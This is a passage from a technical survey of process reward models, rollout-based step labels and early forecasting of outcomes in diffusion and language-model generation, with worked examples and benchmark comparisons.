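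In two training runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six outputs had at least two outputs with a shared opening. A group counts even if two outputs share only their first word, so this figure is a poor measure of how much of the text gets step-level credit. The shared portion grew substantially during training.

The proof also shows a weakness. Suppose three of six outputs share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the others earn 0.5 each. The opening's average is 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so training makes it less likely, even though the best output started with it. This effect is multiplied by n, the number of outputs that share the opening, so here it triples. Sullivan and Koller remove this factor by dividing each token's contribution by the number of outputs that share it. The change raised the average score on five mathematics tests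 in three of four comparisons, in one case from 53.9% to 57.4%.

This result connects outcome rewards to value, which is different from soundness. GRPO still rewards an opening that contains an error if outputs that begin with it often reach the right answer.

### Making step scores agree with the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, approach the gap from the other side, with a PRM whose step scores must add up to a prediction of the result. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, assumes that a wrong solution contains a first fatal step, after which it can no longer reach the right answer. For each step t, the network estimates h(t), the chance that this step is fatal if none of the earlier ones was. The chance that the solution is still intact after step t is then:

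S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If h is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three steps of a solution, S falls from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.36. After the last step, S is the predicted chance that the answer is right. Training raises this number for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, and also teaches the network to locate the first fatal step. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the final prediction.

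Zhang and colleagues describe S(t) as the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, but before the last step it measures whether the work so far is sound and leaves out mistakes still to come. S starts at 1 and can only fall, while an exact forecast must be able to rise. In the two-lemma proof, for example, the weak model's value rises once it proves the first lemma, but S would start at 1 and, if the network made no errors, stay there. An operator deciding whether to stop a run would need to estimate the chance of later mistakes separately.

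When the method guided a beam search on MATH500 problems, using a seven-billion-parameter model and 100 samples, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM and 60.7% for an ORM. Zhang and colleagues also used it for reinforcement learning without checking final answers. The resulting model scored 77.8% on MATH500, slightly above the 76.2% of a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Combining both rewards gave 80.4%.

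The method depended on step labels, which locate the first fatal step in a solution. With a smaller model choosing among 128 finished solutions, it scored 56.6% with all the labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. Without the labels, more solutions to choose from made the results worse, so requiring the step scores to agree with the outcome was not enough to find the errors. The labels came from rollouts rather than people, which reduces the annotation work but means they have the same weaknesses as rollouts.

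### When better answers come with worse reasoning

Rewarding steps does not necessarily produce better reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long answers. They measured final answers on 1,319 questions and the validity of the reasoning on 45:

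| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Uesato and colleagues had found that process feedback gave similar final answers and better reasoning. In this study, rewarding only steps gave better answers and worse reasoning, although the abstract describes the reasoning as more valid. The model trained this way wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, possibly because the reward checked each calculation separately, not whether the steps fitted together.

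Adding a small reward for the final answer was associated with much more valid reasoning, but the size of that difference is uncertain because it comes from only 45 questions and one very small model. A mixture with 10% of the weight on steps scored 49.3% on final answers, below the model with no step reward. Step rewards probably help a model that often fails by itself partly because the reference solutions contain more information than a final answer.

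## How early the ending can be known

An early forecast can fail because the forecaster is poor or because the ending isn't settled yet. Better training or more computation would help with the first problem, but nothing would help with the second. Most published accuracy figures combine the two kinds of failure.

### A perfect forecaster with an AUC of 0.81

Suppose half of all partial outputs have a value of 0.9 and the other half have a value of 0.3, and a forecaster knows these numbers exactly. Overall, 60% of the runs succeed. The 0.9 group supplies 75% of the successes, and the 0.3 group supplies 87.5% of the failures. With ties counted as half, the forecaster's AUC is:

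0.875 × 0.75 + ½ × (0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75) ≈ 0.81

No forecaster looking at the same partial outputs can beat this. But a poor forecaster could also score 0.81 on outputs whose endings are already settled, so the AUC alone doesn't show whether better forecasts are possible.

Squared error separates the two cases. If the reward R is 0 or 1, averaging the earlier formula for the error of a forecast f over all partial outputs gives:

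E[(f − R)²] = E[(f − V)²] + E[V(1 − V)]

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is exact. In the example, the second term is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. A forecaster that always predicts 0.6 has a total error of 0.24, so better forecasting could reduce this by at most 0.09.

Finishing each partial output twice measures the second term without a forecaster. Two independent completions get different rewards with probability 2V(1 − V), so the remaining uncertainty is half the rate of disagreement. In the example, the completions disagree 30% of the time, which again gives 0.15. Two completions give little information about one partial output, but pairs from a thousand partial outputs give a good estimate of the average.

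### When the features of an image become fixed

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) tested how early an image's final class can be known, using small image models each trained on two classes of picture, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped generation partway, finished the noisy image twice with fresh random noise, and used a classifier to check whether both endings showed the same class. At high noise, the endings agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. As the noise fell, agreement rose to nearly 100% around a point they call the speciation time.

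They also predict when this happens. In their version of the noising process, the image shrinks by a factor of e^(−t) while the variance of the noise approaches 1. Let Λ be the variance of the clean images along the direction in which they differ most, which here separates the two classes. The noise hides the class once this variance has shrunk to about 1:

Λ·e^(−2t) = 1, so t = ½·log Λ

For pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. On the noise scale used earlier, where 1 is pure noise and 0 is a clean image, the class becomes fixed at about 0.59 for the smaller images and 0.77 for the larger ones. It becomes fixed earlier in larger images because more pixels give evidence of the class at the same noise level.

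*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) studies the short intervals in which features become fixed. Li and Chen take a finished image, add noise, denoise it again and check which features survive. Four groups of numbers, centred on −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, can illustrate their theory. As noise is added, the gap of 200 within each pair shrinks to the size of the noise at about time t = 5.3, and the gap of 29,800 between the pairs at about t = 10.3. If we start from one group and add noise until a time well between these two, denoising leads back to either group in the same pair but not to the other pair. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so it fixes the pair first and the exact group later.

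Li and Chen then tested 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, using a schedule of 500 steps. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25% between 480 and 490 steps of added noise, which corresponds to 10 to 20 steps after the start of generation. The car's size became fixed mostly between steps 10 and 30, and its colour more gradually between steps 30 and 50. In portraits of laboratory technicians, apparent gender became fixed later, 16% to 20% of the way through generation. Each test used a single prompt, so the order could differ for other pictures.

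Many image samplers add no random noise after the start, so the initial noise, called the seed, determines the final image. Finishing the same noisy image twice gives the same picture. Any error in an early forecast therefore comes from the forecaster, including the large error of one-step previews at high noise. The practical question is how early a quick method can predict the final image.

### Dropping unpromising seeds

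Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, start with eight seeds and score their one-step previews. They keep four seeds a quarter of the way through and two at the halfway point, then finish both and choose the better one. The number of denoising steps equals that of four complete images:

8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4

The best of the eight seeds survived the first cut about 80% of the time, and the best of four survived the second about 90% of the time. These rates suggest the best seed reaches the end about 72% of the time, compared with 25% if the cuts were random. Losing it usually did little harm, since each cut lowered the best available ImageReward score by only about 0.01 on average, except with the weakest of the three image models.

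People judged that 71.3% of the SDXL images chosen this way matched their prompts, compared with 68.2% when the researchers finished four seeds and kept the best. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the figures were 84.1% and 83.1%. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for aesthetic quality, because it depends more on fine detail that appears late.

Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, skip the preview and train probes on the image model's internal activations. The table shows how well the probes' rankings matched the final rankings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where 1 means identical rankings:

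| Final score | 10% of the way | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Guo and colleagues explain the differences partly by what each score measures. ImageReward depends largely on composition, which forms early, while HPSv2.1 is more sensitive to texture. But missing texture is probably not the main problem, because the lower correlations should rise as texture appears, and they barely changed even 60% of the way through. The probes may be limiting the correlations instead. Guo and colleagues also point out that some scores fall in a narrow range, which makes images hard to rank.

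Guo and colleagues' results for choosing seeds are harder to interpret. With FLUX.1-dev, keeping one of five seeds after 20% of the denoising steps raised the average ImageReward score from 0.92 to 1.79. In a second test, with a similar starting average of 0.95, keeping one of ten seeds raised it to only about 1.36, and keeping one of 100 raised it to about 1.45. Choosing from more seeds should not give a worse result, so the smaller gains are the safer estimate. They also report a 64% saving, but this is relative to finishing all five seeds. Compared with generating one image from a random seed, which would on average score the starting average, the method takes 1.8 times as many denoising steps.

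Other early signals come from cross-attention, which measures how strongly each part of the image draws on each word of the prompt. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.9 for predicting final quality from attention patterns in the first denoising steps. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) uses attention to the prompt's most important words to screen seeds without training a predictor.

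How good an image a seed produces also depends on which model finishes it. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) reports one test that chose among four seeds for FLUX.1-dev using two-step images from FLUX.1-schnell, a faster related model. With ImageReward as the scorer, this recovered only 10% of the gain from choosing among the finished images. With PickScore, it recovered 16%. Two steps may be too few to judge a seed, and the faster model may also turn the same seed into a different picture.

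### Forks in a text

Because language models usually pick their tokens at random, the ending of a run can remain undecided until a particular word appears. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls such words forking tokens. For example, a story in which Billy wakes up in a spaceship will differ from one in which he wakes up in a hotel. Researchers can locate forking tokens by replacing one token with a likely alternative, completing both versions many times and comparing the endings. Bigelow and colleagues expect most tokens to affect only superficial features of the text. They argue that a fork in an unexpected place might mean that the model had not planned its final response.

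*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) looks for decisive sentences in a chain of reasoning. Resampling can also find these, by comparing the endings of runs that continue from the original sentence with the endings of runs that continue from a replacement. A quicker measure is how much attention a sentence receives from sentences several steps later. Using this measure, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that many influential sentences plan or reflect on the work instead of adding calculations or facts. But attention doesn't show whether changing a sentence would change the final answer, so resampling is the more direct test.

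*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extends critical windows to language models. In a simple demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B filled five blanks, each with two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". If every choice were even, the chance of reproducing all five answers would start at 1 in 32 and double as each blank was filled. In the experiment, the chance jumped exactly where each choice appeared in the text, so before that point even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability for each option.

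They also took solutions to 400 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, cut each solution at various points, and completed each opening 100 times. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. These windows appeared in 42.2% of the solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen2.5 7B. They often coincided with important mistakes.

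The definition misses many questions whose answers are settled from the start. If a model has an 80% chance of giving a particular answer before writing anything, that answer's probability can't jump by more than 0.5 unless it first falls. Qwen's figure might therefore be lower partly because its answers are more consistent.

Evidence about the ending can also build up slowly. In another of their examples, a solver takes a helpful step with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode. Telling the modes apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² steps, however long the solution is. This is roughly 100 steps if Δ is 0.1 and 2,500 if it is 0.02, so a monitor might detect a weak solver only after most of the budget is gone.

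### Answers that appear halfway through

Diffusion language models start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many rounds. In each round, the model predicts all the missing tokens but keeps only some of the predictions, so researchers can read a provisional answer long before the text is complete. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the theory of speciation also applies to diffusion models for discrete data, which include these language models.

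Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded when the right answer first appeared among the top predictions of LLaDA-8B on GSM8K. When the model kept tokens in random positions, the right answer had appeared by the halfway point in 97.2% of cases. When it kept the tokens with the highest confidence, this fell to 24.2%, though adding the word "Answer:" at the end of the text raised it to 75.8%. How early the answer appears therefore depends heavily on the order in which the model fills in the text.

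These figures overstate how early anyone could know the ending. They include only runs that ended with the right answer, and they mark when that answer first appeared, even if it later disappeared. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) shows that for a notable share of questions, the right answer appeared during generation but the final answer was wrong.

Prophet, a method from Li, Zhou and colleagues, is a better test because it decides when to stop without knowing the right answer. It measures the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens at each position in the answer. When the average gap is large enough, it fills in all the remaining tokens at once. The required gap is largest in the first third of the process and smallest in the last. Prophet cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy, so a simple rule can detect that at least some answers have settled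 early.

*Just on Time* (2026) applies a similar rule to each token separately, which makes sense because different parts of a text settle at different times. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that answer tokens tended to stabilise earlier than the reasoning around them. Even for the same text, the settling time depends on the measure. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four measures in three runs of LLaDA, including the stability of predictions and the model's certainty, and found that they settled at different times but in a consistent order.

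### When the early favourite loses

Changes of answer can also be useful. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by repeatedly passing its internal state through the same layers, without generating text. The researchers could read its preferred answer after every pass. They gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options 25 times and ran 30 passes.

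The model backtracked in 32% of cases, meaning one answer led for at least three passes in a row before another took the lead and kept it to the end. For example, when asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy when the model backtracked. It reached the right answer in about 52% of those cases, so if the 34% is a relative gain, its accuracy in the other cases was about 39%.

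Backtracking may not have caused the improvement, because the questions that led to backtracking may have differed in other ways. But a monitor that treated the early favourite as the final answer would have been wrong in nearly a third of cases, and stopping at that point would have lost many correct answers.

As Cui and Ye describe the process, each pass follows from the previous one without any random choice, so the question and the order of the options fix the final answer from the start. The early favourite is still a poor forecast of that answer. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three wrong options at random. A forecaster could therefore improve by trusting an early lead less when the leading option closely resembles the question.

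### What an average over time hides

In images, the class, background and layout tend to settle early, and fine texture settles late. Text has no such fixed order. Some answers are nearly certain from the prompt alone, and in some agent runs failure is already likely by the first round. Other endings depend on a word near the end.

Averaging accuracy over a whole run hides these differences. Suppose one monitor is right 50% of the time during the first 60% of a run and always right after that. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%. A second monitor that is right 70% of the time throughout has the same average. The first can't save any computation early on, but it can reliably prevent a harmful action in the last third of the run. The second gives some useful warning from the start but never becomes reliable.

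A score averaged over runs can mislead even when it is measured at a single moment. Suppose every run has even odds of success until its ending becomes fixed, and this is equally likely to happen at any point in the run. Halfway through, an exact forecaster gives half of the runs a probability of 0 or 1 and the other half 0.5. Its AUC is 0.875, yet for half of the runs it can do no better than a coin flip. An operator who sees the individual forecasts can act on the settled runs and let the others continue.

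## Whether a promising partial solution is also a correct one

A forecast can accurately predict how a solution will end but poorly indicate whether the work so far is correct. Suppose a partial solution contains the line 17 × 6 = 112 (the product is 102). A capable model might correct the mistake and reach the right answer in 70% of its continuations, so the partial solution's value, meaning its chance of ending correctly, is 0.7. Another partial solution may have no mistakes but stop just before a hard calculation that the model gets right only 30% of the time, so its value is 0.3. Anyone who used value to measure correctness would prefer the solution with the mistake.

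Xie, Xu and colleagues argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning itself, so it should not change with the model that continues from it. The step's value, meaning the chance that continuing from it will succeed, does change with the model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work suggesting that correctness and value could be orthogonal, meaning that neither helps to predict the other. That is probably too strong, since mistakes usually lower the chance of success, though exceptions are common on hard problems.

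The benchmark *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to GSM8K's school problems contained a mistake, as did 18.8% of those to MATH problems. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from models available in 2024, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

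Researchers use ProcessBench to test whether a process reward model (PRM) can find the first mistake. They combine two percentages into a score called F1:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first mistake, and b is the share of sound solutions that it approves. A PRM that approves everything gets an F1 score of 0, because a is 0. The F1 scores below are averages over the four problem sets unless stated otherwise.

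### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels take a lot of expert work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts, and many later PRMs followed their procedure:

1. Cut a solution after each step.
2. Let a model, called the completer, finish each partial solution N times.
3. Compare the final answers with the known right answer.
4. Give the step a hard label of 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise, or a soft label equal to the share that are right.
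5. Train a PRM to predict these labels.

The procedure defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer, so the labels measure value. The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step. When the resulting PRM picked from 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, 44.5% of its choices on MATH problems were right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for a majority vote.

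To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four completions agreed with them 86% of the time, but agreement fell as the number of completions rose. This follows from the rule. If a partial solution has value V, all N completions fail with probability (1 − V)^N, so:

P(label is "correct") = 1 − (1 − V)^N

| Chance of success | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
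|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | nearly 100% |

If one successful rollout is enough to label a step "correct", a step with a 10% chance of success gets that label 57% of the time with eight rollouts. The label is then wrong if the step is a mistake that the completer occasionally repairs. If the step is sound and the problem is just hard, the label is wrong the other 43% of the time, when every rollout fails. More rollouts make the first error more likely and the second less likely. Soft labels avoid this problem because they approach the step's true chance of success as the number of rollouts grows, but that chance still doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

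Hard labels also tend to place a mistake too late. Suppose the chance of success drops to 10% at the mistake and stays there. The first label of 0 then falls on the right step 43% of the time, one step late 25% of the time and two steps late 14% of the time. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. The rollout labels tended to place the mistake too late on questions that the completer usually solved, and large delays were rarer than small ones. On questions it rarely solved, the most common error was placing the mistake too early, because the completer failed even from a correct beginning.

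The 86% agreement was also measured on easy problems. On the harder problems of PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, Xie and colleagues found that hard labels matched the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models completed the solutions.

### Three sources of labels compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this problem. The team created rollout labels from about 500,000 questions, with six to eight solutions per question and eight completions per step. PRMs trained on these labels were worse at choosing answers than a majority vote, and much worse at finding mistakes than a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset.

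The team then compared three sources of labels: rollouts, human annotators, and a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. In the best-of-8 test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the PRM chose one.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
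| Rollouts, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests, but the rankings of the other three sources are exactly reversed between the two. Human labels gave the best detector of mistakes and the worst selector of answers, while the team's rollout labels gave the worst detector and the best selector. The differences in selection are small, and all four PRMs scored below the majority vote's 66.2%. The differences in F1 are much larger. The fairest comparison is between the team's rollouts and the judge, because both labelled the same solutions. PRM800K, the source of the human labels, contains different solutions, so its advantage in F1 may not come only from the labels.

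Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K they gave an F1 of 74.0, better than the 68.2 from human labels. On Omni-MATH they gave only 19.8, compared with 44.3 from human labels, even though the human labels covered only MATH problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the team's rollouts made both kinds of error one would expect from its labels. It located the first mistake in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of sound ones.

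The team's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first mistake at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on them found mistakes much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter works because the two methods usually fail for different reasons. A completer may repair a wrong step, but the judge can still mark the step as wrong. The filter can't detect a mistake that both methods miss.

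Filtering also gave hard labels a clear advantage over soft ones. The two had performed about equally well on the original three million samples, before filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues explain that soft labels score many correct steps below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect steps.

They also tried requiring more successes before calling a step correct, and results worsened as the threshold rose, even though the original rule is lenient. A stricter rule penalises sound work on hard problems. If each of eight completions from a sound step has a 30% chance of success, the original one-success rule wrongly marks the step incorrect 6% of the time. A rule that required more than half of them to succeed would do so 94% of the time.

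The team's final seven-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, beating the majority vote and all four PRMs in the table on both tests.

### Why selection by final answer rewards leniency

Best-of-8 scores only final answers, so it can give a higher score to a PRM that is worse at detecting errors. Suppose a strict PRM and a lenient one each choose between two solutions. The first solution reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out, and the second reaches a wrong answer through a subtle error that both PRMs miss. The strict PRM detects the cancelling mistakes and selects the second solution, which is scored as wrong. The lenient PRM misses those mistakes too, rates the first solution's answer as more plausible, and selects that solution, which is scored as right.

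ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning. A PRM that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the mistake in 1.2% of them. The PRM trained on human labels located it in 28.2%, and the team's final seven-billion-parameter PRM in 56.0%. Developers who choose between PRMs only by best-of-8 would hardly notice this difference.

Such developers may even end up with an ORM without realising it. Whether a PRM multiplies a solution's step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest score usually determines whether the solution is selected. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. An actual 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9% on best-of-8 but only 38.9 on ProcessBench.

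How to combine step scores also depends on what they measure. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. But a value already estimates the chance that the finished solution will be correct, so multiplying values counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the two-lemma proof from earlier, the weak model's value is 0.45 after the first lemma and 1 after the second. The product is 0.45, but the proof is complete and correct, so the right score is the last value. The Qwen team's tests were consistent with this. PRMs trained on rollouts chose best when using their last score, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum.

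### Discounting successes that needed a correction

Xie and colleagues correct rollout labels before training. For each completion that reaches the right answer, they use a language model to check whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labeled. If one does, they count the completion as a failure for that step. In the example with 17 × 6, a completion that goes back and changes 112 to 102 would no longer be evidence that the original line was correct.

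This reflection-aware correction improved the labels in every setting tested, but many errors remained. With one seven-billion-parameter completer, agreement with human labels rose from 61% to 68%, or to 71% with a larger judge. The correction can't help with sound steps that the completer failed to build on, because a later failure is not evidence about the earlier step. For these, the method trains a PRM, replaces any label that differs greatly from the PRM's prediction, and trains again. This can remove isolated errors, but it may reinforce a systematic error that the PRM has learned.

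On ProcessBench, F1 was 30.4 with raw labels, 44.3 with corrected labels, and 57.4 after the repeated training. On a best-of-8 test, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

Ding and colleagues got a similar result without a judge. Because the true mistake often lies slightly before the first step labeled 0, their method gives soft labels to the two preceding steps, adjusted for how often the completer solves the question. Their best PRM reached an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Most of that advantage came from GSM8K, where their PRM scored 80.9 against 68.2. It scored lower on OlympiadBench, 45.9 against 50.7, and the two were level on Omni-MATH. Cleaned rollout labels can therefore match human labels on average but still do worse, or no better, on the hardest problems.

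### Weakest-link training

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid rollouts and learn from final answers alone. They assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. For each partial solution, their PRM predicts the probability pₜ that it already contains a mistake. Training combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution:

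P(solution is wrong) = Σ wₜ·pₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

A small α puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious point, and increasing α spreads the weight more evenly. If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.87 at α = 0.2 and 0.52 at α = 1. Training compares the prediction with whether the final answer was wrong. The PRM can learn where mistakes occur, because sound openings also appear in successful solutions, and marking them as mistakes makes the predictions for those solutions worse.

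Taking the highest probability did not work. The text up to the last step contains the whole solution, so the PRM learned to judge the solution only at that step and gave meaningless scores to earlier steps. The softer weighting makes it learn from those steps too.

Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter process reward model on Math-Shepherd's solutions. It reached an F1 of 40.2 with only the final answers as labels, compared with 27.8 with rollout labels. A three-billion-parameter model scored 37.6 and 21.8. Training on final answers also made the model slightly better at choosing among finished solutions. It averaged 55.2% on MATH problems, compared with 53.8% for rollout labels and 50.2% for a majority vote.

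The method still performs worse than PRMs trained on human step labels. Another experiment suggests that much of the gap comes from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which violate the method's main assumption. The researchers labelled solutions from PRM800K by whether people had found a mistake anywhere in them, without marking where it was. A PRM trained on these labels found mistakes almost as well as one trained on every step label. Labels for the soundness of the whole solution were therefore nearly enough, but a final answer does not reliably show whether the reasoning was sound.

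### Process reward models without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) estimate where a solution goes wrong without using step labels or known answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a suspected mistake and a minus sign after the mistake. A language model gives the probability of each sign, and the product of these probabilities measures how plausible that location is.

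Suppose a solution has three steps and the model's probabilities of a plus sign are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, in order. The probability that the first mistake is in step two is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For step one it is 0.1, for step three about 0.05, and for no mistake about 0.22.

The method evaluates many solutions in one long text, so the model can use earlier solutions and their proposed marks as examples. It then trains a process reward model (PRM) to choose the marks most plausible together. The researchers had to correct for a shortcut, because marking the mistake at the same position in every solution could make the joint score very high.

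The unsupervised PRM averaged an F1 of 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. On best-of-8, it averaged 60.1%, while nine supervised PRMs ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. One of the nine, the Qwen team's PRM, was much better at finding mistakes, with an F1 of 73.5, but its best-of-8 score of 60.6% was only half a percentage point higher than the unsupervised PRM's.

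Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how useful it is. They also trained a language model on the PRM's scores alone, and it scored 82.9% on MATH problems, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from checking final answers. Weak error detection may therefore matter little to a user who only needs right answers, but it matters to a student or a mathematician who needs to rely on the argument.

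### Choosing which partial solution to continue

The Qwen team treats the mixing of value and correctness as a flaw in PRMs. But value is the right quantity for guiding a search, because the aim is to pick partial solutions that the model is likely to finish successfully. Extending a sound opening is a poor use of computation if the model can't complete it, and a mistake that the model can repair may not affect the final answer.

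Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give this argument a mathematical form. Their method repeatedly resamples a set of partial solutions, as Feynman-Kac steering does with images. They looked for weights that minimise the random error introduced by the last round of resampling, and then worked backwards through the earlier rounds. The best weight for a partial solution s is proportional to:

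√E[reward² | s] = √V(s)

The two sides are equal because a reward of 0 or 1 is its own square. If two openings have values of 0.64 and 0.04, the first should get four times as many copies. If both openings were sound, a perfect measure of step correctness would give them the same weight, because such a measure ignores how likely the model is to finish them correctly.

In their experiments, guiding the search by predicted step correctness did not help. Math-Shepherd's scores worked better, and a value model trained for the generator itself worked better still, which is expected if value depends on which model finishes the solution. With 240 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-7B, the full method solved 60.8% of a set of MATH problems, and a majority vote solved 52.8%. Weighting the votes by a PRM's scores solved 55.2% when the PRM was trained on human labels and 52.6% when it was trained on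 Math-Shepherd's labels.

A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a beam search that kept four partial solutions and tried eight continuations of each. On MATH problems, the search reached the right answer 59.8% of the time when guided by a PRM trained on human step labels, and 75.2% of the time when guided by a value model trained on final answers. In another test, the same generator scored 65.8% with a single unguided attempt, so guiding the search by step correctness may have been worse than not searching at all.

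The scores therefore suit different decisions:

| Score | What it estimates | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | Whether the reasoning so far is sound | Locating mistakes, checking a proof, teaching |
| Value or soft rollout label | How likely a particular model is to finish with the right answer | Choosing what to continue or stop |
| Hard rollout label | Whether that model succeeded at least once in N attempts | Rough training data, preferably filtered |
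| ORM score | Whether a finished solution has the right answer | Choosing among finished solutions |

Gan and colleagues also trained a PRM on both kinds of label. For each step it estimates a break probability, the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability, the chance that it fixes an earlier mistake. These update the probability that the current reasoning is sound:

P(sound after) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(unsound before) × repair

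Suppose the probability that the solution is correct so far is 0.1 after the line 17 × 6 = 112. If the next line corrects the product and has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the probability of being correct rises to about 0.91. The score in Conditional Reward Modeling could only fall. Human step labels train the intermediate probabilities and final answers train the last one, which also affects the estimates for earlier steps.

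In tests with a four-billion-parameter PRM, combining the labels helped with both search and finding mistakes. The search column gives the average over MATH and a set of Chinese exam problems:

| Version | Right answers in beam search | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Final answers only | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both, without repair | 68.9% | 64.5 |
| Both, with repair | 72.2% | 65.8 |

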